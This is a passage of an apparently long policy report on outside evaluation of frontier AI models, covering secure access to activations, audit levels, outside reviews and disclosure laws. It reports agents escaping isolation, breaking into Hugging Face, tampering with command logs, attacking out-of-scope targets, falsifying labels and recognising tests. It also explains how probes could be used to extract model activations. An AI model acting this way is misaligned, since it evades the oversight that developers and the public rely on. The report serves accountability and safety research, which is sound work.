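The only solution is a = 2 and b = 3, so the evaluator has recovered both weights from two observations. A matrix that turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192 others contains about 67 million weights, but 8,192 suitable observations of its inputs and outputs would determine them all. Real models contain steps that are not simple multiplication, and rounding makes the calculation harder. The evaluator would also need both the inputs and the outputs of the matrix, and activations from a single layer do not include both.

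Evaluators also learn some secrets directly, such as which attacks get past a model's safety filters, and someone could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who evaluate several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Hurel and colleagues compare these dangers in a matrix of access types and security risks, which they developed with 39 experts. They rate a risk as high when an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

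- Sending queries creates a high risk that someone will bypass the model's safety controls, and a medium risk of theft, because a competitor could train a copy on the answers.
- Reading a model's internals creates a high risk of theft and accidental exposure.
- Changing a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, creates a high risk of tampering, safety bypass, harmful use and access that continues after the evaluation.

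The RUSI team conclude that permission to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, which is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning belongs at a lower level than reading activations. But the row for reading internals covers weights as well as activations, and its examples of theft involve copying weights and architecture, so its rating probably overstates the risk of letting an evaluator see one layer of activations, let alone a probe score. They acknowledge that the ratings are only indicative.

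The simplest protection is to keep evaluators and data on the company's premises. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean rooms", where selected people examine confidential information without taking part in decisions that could exploit it. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, or company-monitored laptops for auditors. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation in principle but think it isn't feasible for now, so they develop safeguards for remote work. The most useful remote access here would be what they call "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

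### Returning a score without the activations

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a way to build this kind of access. It combines confidential computing, a standard interface for measuring a model's internals, and a controlled output channel. The interface would provide measurements without revealing the raw weights. A stricter version could hide the activations as well, as in this invented example:

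1. The company loads its model onto a server that keeps data encrypted in memory while it computes. The processor signs a record of the software it is running, and a researcher checks this against the program that both sides approved.
2. The researcher sends 4,000 labelled transcripts, encrypted so that the company can't read them.
3. The server runs the model on the transcripts, records the activations at layer 40, and trains a probe on most of them. It uses the rest to measure the probe's error rates.
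4. The researcher sends 10,000 new transcripts, and the server scores them.
5. The output channel releases the error rates and a yes or no for each new transcript. The server then deletes the activations and the probe.

If each new transcript contained 1,000 tokens and each activation contained 8,192 numbers, the researcher would receive 10,000 yes-or-no answers instead of about 82 billion numbers. Those answers would still be enough to calculate a flagged rate and correct it for the probe's errors.

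A probe's score doesn't reveal the activation behind it, because it compresses many numbers into one. Suppose an activation consists of the numbers 2, −1 and 4, and the probe's weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.25. The score before any rescaling is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 1. Even someone who knows the weights can't work out the activation from that score, because many other activations would also give 1.

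The protection fails if researchers can supply as many probes as they like. For a three-number activation, a probe with weights of 1, 0 and 0 would return the first number, and two similar probes would return the other two. For an activation of 8,192 numbers, 8,192 such probes would recover everything. The output channel has to limit how many probes anyone can run on the same text, and return only rounded scores or yes-or-no answers. It also has to count different users' requests together, because users could otherwise pool their results.

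Brundage and colleagues want secure environments to protect auditors too, by hiding their tests from companies. If the labelled transcripts stayed private, an outside body could reuse them on several companies' models, which would make the results easier to compare.

But the researcher still needs to know that the server holds the same model the public uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the audited and released models, which might involve sending both the same prompts and checking whether their answers follow the same pattern. This would probably catch a company that substituted a different model, though it might miss small changes.

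Such a system is also bad for exploration. When Anthropic investigated why Opus 4.6 had misreported a tool's answer, its researchers moved from features to an attribution graph to a verbalizer as they learned more. A researcher who gets only yes or no from a fixed probe could confirm a rate but could not investigate a surprising result this way. Exploratory work would still require on-site access or a more flexible interface that reveals more.

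Nobody has yet shown that this works on a frontier model. The designers consider the confidential-computing technology ready for production, but the measurement interface still has to be built and tested. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related system on secure Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large computations.

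### How much is enough?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor gains from deeper access, more data and more computing power. In their most relevant experiment, they trained probes to detect lies in four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They began with the text of the models' replies, then added word probabilities, then activations from layers progressively further from the output. They also varied the size of the probe and the number of transcripts, from 100 to 3,000.

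Access to one layer near the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Data could make up for only part of the missing access.

| What the auditor has | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one layer of activations | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one layer of activations | 0.98 |

Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. If these results hold for closed models, a company could give auditors most of the benefit by exposing a single layer, which would reveal much less about the weights than exposing every layer.

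One layer was not always enough. On Mistral, the smallest model, the probe kept improving as it read more layers. Text alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a regulator who studied only Gemma might wrongly conclude that auditors hardly need access to activations.

Even with the most access and data, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training set to 0.67 on other kinds. On one new kind, where the model picks a different answer because the user has stated a harmful intention, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. Using more layers sometimes made the results worse. The training lies came from models instructed to lie, and the activations may have contained traces of that instruction, a problem Kumar also found in his probes. Deeper access therefore cannot replace good labels, and an auditor who gets activations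 but only one type of training example may trust a bad detector.

Access can also help auditors catch a dishonest developer. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, having the developer sometimes answer a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction could not detect the substitution. Access to the raw score, the last hidden layer and the first hidden layer each helped, because the developer would have to fake all of them consistently. These classifiers are tiny compared with a language model, but the result shows a weakness of returning only a probe score. An auditor who sees less has to rely more on the signed record of what the server ran.

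Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and companies can use such measurements to negotiate, for example by trading some access for more data. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical, since some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outputs even with full information about the training data. The lie-detection results support both views, because 30 times as many transcripts nearly, but not fully, made up for the missing layer.

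### How much confidence does access buy?

An auditor might measure evaluation awareness correctly in a flagship product and still miss a more worrying internal prototype. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". Their four assurance levels (AAL) grade how far an audit rules out such mistakes and how much confidence it supports. These are separate from the similarly labeled access levels (AL), which describe the access an evaluator gets.

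| Assurance level | Typical access and duration | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions and reasoning text, for weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Some internal access, samples of training logs and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
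| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring, for years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Full access, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are very uncertain, but the levels help readers interpret a report about internal indicators. At AAL-1, an auditor could count remarks in the reasoning text but would mostly take the company's word for its probe results. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations and could examine the model's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance. They would also see samples of training logs, which might reveal whether graders had seen the chain of thought. They could still miss an error that affected only the episodes they had not sampled.

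To rule out undisclosed models, auditors need information about the company as well as its known models. At AAL-3, they would account for the company's computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing capacity. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

### Researchers without a contract

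Most of these proposals are designed for contracted evaluators, who sign confidentiality agreements and test a model shortly before its release. University researchers usually have to work with the released product. Its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits can make it impossible to collect enough data for a reliable result. But they can study a released model for months without delaying a launch, provided the company keeps it available.

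Outside researchers also need to be free to publish, because research that others can't read or repeat does little to make figures comparable across companies. A contracted evaluator can still give a company useful private advice under a contract that restricts public statements. A company could reasonably review a paper for secrets, but a right to veto unflattering results would defeat the purpose.

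Companies have some reason to be wary of giving many people access. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators' security before granting access and making their accounts expire automatically, because stolen or forgotten accounts add to every other risk. A small university group might struggle to meet a demanding security standard on its own.

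A shared facility that ran approved measurements would suit these researchers better than copies of the model. The facility would handle security, so researchers would need only an account and their own labelled transcripts. It could also run a researcher's classifier on the raw chain of thought and return only the counts, which would protect reasoning text that companies refuse to show the public. It would need a budget for computing power, since few universities could pay to run a frontier model on tens of thousands of transcripts.

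Legal risk is another obstacle for researchers without an agreement with the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which protect people who test models in good faith and follow established practices, and the RUSI report includes similar protections among its contract terms. These protections would let many more groups try different probes on the same model, which would be valuable because probe results depend heavily on the team's choices. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a large number of more independent auditors with less. A company could use both, with contracted teams investigating unreleased models in depth and academics repeating the published measurements after release.

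## What have outsiders checked or repeated so far?

Since 2025, outsiders have published several checks on frontier developers, most of which examined reasoning text or company documents. These checks vary a lot in reliability. Most are reviews, and a few come close to independent replication, but many published figures still depend entirely on the developer's word.

### Two outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

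The UK AI Security Institute came closest to replicating an internal indicator on a closed model. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with access to its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI published a summary in the model's system card.

In one test, Astra had to answer competition maths problems immediately, without writing any reasoning. The institute reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long people need to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, almost nine times the 3.6 minutes of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation. This supports OpenAI's statement that Astra can do far more than earlier models without a chain of thought.

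The institute warns that contamination may have inflated the figure, meaning Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. Even modest contamination can matter. Suppose a model had memorised the answers to 20% of the problems of a certain length and could solve 37.5% of the rest. It would get 20% + 80% × 37.5% = 50% right, so its measured horizon would be that length, even though it could solve only 37.5% of new problems that long. The comparison between the models would be less distorted if GPT-5.6 Sol had memorised the same answers. Newly written problems would be a better check.

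Using its own test, the institute independently replicated the large rise in controllability that OpenAI measured from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but its results differed from OpenAI's on the level.

The institute judged Astra's reasoning readable overall, but more compressed than that of earlier models and with more unclear phrases.

The reasoning summaries that users can request from Astra were often missing, including up to 80% of them on long simulated cybersecurity runs. This matters to anyone who plans to follow Astra from outside.

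The institute had limited time and did not complete its agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools. It did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI's main finding, the drop in Astra's scores on its monitorability suite, therefore still depends on OpenAI's own measurement.

OpenAI and the institute got different results in alignment tests of whether models attack targets outside their assigned task. OpenAI planted tempting targets of this kind in a set of very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, though OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks. The institute simulated a hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did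 not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The reasoning text made these attacks more worrying and harder to interpret. In a subset of runs likely to produce attacks, Astra's reasoning always addressed which targets were in scope, and the model often went ahead anyway. Its reasoning also frequently raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

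Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

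Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Like OpenAI, Apollo found that Astra mentions tests more often than an earlier model, but the two teams used different earlier models and very different tasks.

### Reading the agents' reasoning after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

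In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and these changed the explanation of the attack. It seems to have been mainly a search for clues about an automated scorer. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. Someone who saw only the break-in might reasonably assume that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

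In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the record so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but subtler ones would be harder to detect. Measuring a model through its transcripts depends on the transcripts being genuine.

The investigation also shows how outsiders can check whether a company has given them a fair sample. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The researchers then picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. They estimate that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant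 activity on the board.

OpenAI set several limits:

- The investigation covered seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. Message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, were out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim snippets of reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, so they paraphrased others.
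- The researchers could not query the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

METR states that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

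The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. Its agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

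This outside review was unusually thorough, but nobody could rerun the agents or examine their activations. It also did not address what caused the attack, which a developer would most need to know to prevent another. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

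### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR assesses the argument, so a report can fail review even if all its figures are right.

METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report from the summer of 2025, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw drafts of the report with and without the redactions. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a version of the sabotage report dated 11 February and then a revised one that it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally clearly represented, but that more analysis would help in places.

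The review of another Anthropic report was much less favourable. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. This doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. METR (2026) published its original review with an updated one that covers changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

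A reviewer who sees the unredacted text can tell the public whether the hidden parts matter. But a reviewer who works from documents would struggle to find a faulty measurement. For example, a probe meant to detect evaluation awareness might instead have learned to recognise the style of test prompts. The report could describe the probe accurately, draw a cautious conclusion, and still be wrong. Someone would have to run the probe on other transcripts to find the error.

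### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Working without private access, the Norwegian research organisation Simula examined how much of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 outsiders could check, and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public interface does not offer.

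These are ordinary benchmarks, and the activation results in the same card are even harder to repeat. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not even query the models. Anthropic had shut off all access to them to comply with a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

Simula found similar problems in the other companies' cards, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about comparisons with other models and about contamination. Its sharpest criticism was that Anthropic quietly reported, beneath a reassuring headline, the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. An outside measurement can therefore have much less effect if the company being measured decides how to present it.

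| Outside work | What the outsiders had | What they could not examine | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra | The model and its raw chain of thought, for a limited time | Monitorability in agentic tasks | Independent replication of the rise in controllability |
| Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra | A near-final version for three days, two of them with the chain of thought | GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought | Own measurement, which partly agrees with OpenAI's |
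| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 raw transcripts and the agents' messages, for six days | The main model, its training, and events outside the agreed dates | Outside review |
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | Unredacted drafts or other non-public material | Anything Anthropic did not share | Outside review |
| Simula on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Public system cards | The models and the internal tests | The figures still depend on the developer's word |

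### What open models can stand in for

Researchers can repeat a developer's method much more easily on an open-weight model. For reasoning text, several teams have run public parts of OpenAI's monitorability suite on open models, including Gemma and DiffusionGemma. For activations, teams have built deception probes on Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with the same general technique Anthropic uses to monitor its training.

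This work gives good reason to think that activations contain information missing from the text. It has also exposed weaknesses that a developer might not publicize, such as the false alarms from Shire and Kim's probes after routine updates.

None of this confirms a figure for a closed model. If a university team copied the procedure behind Anthropic's 7.6% figure for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, ran it on Gemma, checked it carefully, and found awareness in 3% of turns, that would show that the procedure can be repeated and roughly how it behaves on Gemma. The true rate for Mythos Preview could still be 7.6%, twice that, or close to zero, because a probe or verbalizer can make different errors on different models.

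A failure on an open model is just as hard to interpret. If the team found no evaluation awareness in Gemma, the method might be bad, or Gemma might be less likely to notice a test. Open models are therefore most useful for finding faults in a method. If a probe fails in the same way on five open models, a developer that relies on a similar probe should have to show that its own does not fail that way.

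### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same. An embedded evaluator could in principle follow a model through training and use the company's internal tools on it.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to be embedded with developers because they have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This would suit internal indicators well. For example, Anthropic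 has said that it saw no dramatic increase in evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, and an embedded team could test that claim by running the same probes on Mythos 5 and its predecessors. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The choice raised questions about independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

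On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also lists SecureBio as an evaluator and says that discussions with other organisations are at an early stage. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says the METR team has six people and doubts that they can audit a company of this size. The team would certainly have to choose carefully what to check, but it should easily be able to repeat one probe measurement.

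OpenAI took longer, and the process caused friction. An October CNBC report, republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), says the company dismissed three employees. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Both were lead authors on the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and publish monitorability. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less, and evaluators often learn from staff which results to ask for.

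On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement does not give them the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a first phase and says it meets the company's commitments under the White House accord that AI companies signed in September.

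### Has anyone repeated an activation-based figure?

No outside team in these cases repeated an activation-based figure for a closed frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research worked from Astra's outputs and reasoning text. METR and Redwood Research worked from transcripts and messages, and METR used Anthropic's documents for its other reviews. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside white-box tests of a closed model.

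Someone may have replicated one of these figures since, or done so under a contract that prevents publication. Even so, the figures discussed earlier for Claude models, such as the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, should for now be treated as self-reported. METR's team at Anthropic and Goodfire's work with OpenAI are the most obvious places to look for a first replication. The most useful replication would report the outside team's own error rates next to its result, even if that result matched the company's.

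## What do laws and agreements make developers disclose?

Companies have mostly let outsiders examine their closed models under voluntary agreements. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that require developers of the most capable models to report on the risks of those models. None of these rules requires a company to publish a particular internal indicator, though the EU rules mention activations and hidden reasoning.

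| Instrument | Who reports | What they report | To whom | From when | Internal indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies with the most capable general-purpose models, if they sign | A full report on each model, and sometimes a public summary | The EU's AI Office, and the public for the summary | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Named as examples, with no required figure |
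| California SB 53 | Developers whose training uses more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A report on each new model, plus a safety framework and summaries of risk from internal use if the developer is large | The public, but the Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents | Signed in September 2025 | Absent |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same framework and model reports as in California, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The public, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | Absent from the duties shared with California |
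| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | The public, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Absent, though an auditor might examine them |
| White House testing framework, August 2026 | Companies that the government invites | Unpublished | The government | Voluntary | Unknown |

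### What the EU's AI Office receives

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

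Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which saves the company paperwork. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show compliance in other ways.

A company that signs sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code, lists what the report contains. Several items bear on internal indicators:

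- a high-level description of the model's architecture, and how it differs from the company's other models
- a summary of any new architecture that greatly improves efficiency or capability
- information for judging whether safeguards work, for example that people find the model's chain of thought less legible
- the limitations of the safeguards, such as training on examples of bad behaviour that makes such behaviour harder to spot later

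These items closely match the issues in dispute over GPT-6 Astra. A looped design that saves a lot of computation would seem to belong under new architectures, and Astra's more compressed reasoning would seem to belong under the effectiveness of safeguards. If OpenAI follows the Code for Astra, the AI Office may already have the facts that outside researchers lacked when they argued about the model. The office can also ask for a detailed description of the architecture, which its staff could use to calculate opaque serial depth.

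The public learns much less, because companies publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

It is less clear whether a probe result has to go into the Model Report. A company must include all model evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored the evaluations. The Code lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, so a measurement of evaluation awareness arguably has to be included. But a company could describe its work on activations as research and leave it out.

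If the result qualifies, the company has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluation. This is a useful check on system cards, where companies choose which transcripts to show, but five samples are too few to reliably catch rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, five random ones have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including a case. The AI Office would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more, but someone there has to suspect a problem first.

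The Code also requires evaluations to be rigorous, meaning accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. For example, a company may show accuracy by reporting how often human labellers agreed, and reproducibility by giving the AI Office its data and code. A good template for a probe would require this evidence, among other things. However, these are only examples, so two companies could meet the standard with quite different evidence.

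### What the Code gives outside evaluators

The Code refers to internal indicators most explicitly in its rules on access. Evaluation teams should get adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", and chains of thought. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for possible next words. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

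These provisions first cover the company's own teams, and a later appendix applies the same standard to independent external evaluators. The words "as appropriate" are open to wide interpretation, so Apollo Research wants official guidelines on what access counts as state of the art. A company can do without external evaluators if it searched early and found no qualified ones, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

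A different duty applies after release and may be more useful for comparison. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model, to its chain of thought if there is one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in rare cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk. OpenAI's contracts for testing unreleased models require written approval before a team publishes.

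One research group could therefore apply to several companies, run the same prompts on each model, and use the same method to count how often the raw reasoning mentions being tested. No company would have to publish its own figure. However, the Code does not define an "adequate number" of evaluators, and this duty covers chains of thought but not activations, so the group could not run a probe.

### The template that three American states share

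California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share a core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, and large ones must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

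In the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, California's legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The duties that follow do little to standardize reports. Each developer sets its own thresholds, and a system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required summaries. The act encourages disclosures that match the industry's best practices but does not require them, so a company that stopped publishing its monitorability scores could still comply.

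The framework may be more useful than the report, because a large developer has to comply with what it writes in its framework. OpenAI has said it would let monitoring get worse only up to a certain point, but gave no figure. If it put a figure in its framework, California could hold it to that limit. If it later made a material change to the framework, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because these commitments are binding, companies have a reason to promise very little.

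The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that claimed low risk while concealing a worrying probe result might break this rule, but one that honestly relied on a bad probe probably would not.

Developers can redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

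### When is a hidden sign of deception an incident?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

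The evidence for this would often be internal, so the developer of a closed model largely decides whether there is anything to report.

Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting, and blame the narrow definition of a reportable incident. The agents' tampering with the record of their commands comes closer to meeting that definition than the break-in does, because the agents were taking a hacking test that was not designed to elicit such tampering. OpenAI could still reasonably argue that small, obvious tests of the tampering technique did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

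### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats California's statement of intent almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

The main difference for comparability is that New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can make rules. It might be able to use this power to specify what a summary must contain, such as a probe's error rates, without a new act. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power, which lets it accept compliance with equivalent federal incident rules.

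Illinois is the first of the three to require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with rules that rely on developers' own documentation. The audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements for auditors' access and for publishing the results.

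How much audits help with internal indicators depends on what auditors check. If they mainly check whether a company follows its framework, they would examine a probe only where the framework relies on one. A company could pass such an audit even if it had promised nothing about activations.

Illinois also has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It is 72 hours, or 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

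Some proposed federal legislation would also require audits of frontier companies, as Goyal and colleagues mention. Voluntary commitments may cover more of a company's internal workings than the state laws do. One such commitment is the White House accord of September 2026, which OpenAI cites for its agreements with outside assessors.

### Reporting to a regulator or to the public

A regulator can receive details that a company would not publish. Under the EU Code, the AI Office sees the Model Report without redactions unless national security law requires them. If several companies reported probe results with error rates, the office could correct for those errors and compare the companies' results. It could also ask every company to repeat its procedure on the same open-weight model.

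This depends on having enough skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

Public reports give less detail than confidential ones, but far more people can check them for mistakes. Much of what is known about the weaknesses of deception probes comes from academics with no official role, who could not have found similar weaknesses in a confidential report.

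California exempts internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public records law, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a similar exemption in New York. Both states will publish yearly reports with anonymized, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

If regulators ever combined companies' internal indicators into a single figure, it would be a poor substitute for separate ones. Suppose three companies each measure evaluation awareness in 4% of transcripts, and a year later the published average is 8%. The rate may have doubled at all three companies, or it may have stayed at 4% at two and risen to 16% at the third. Readers could not tell these situations apart, though they call for very different responses.

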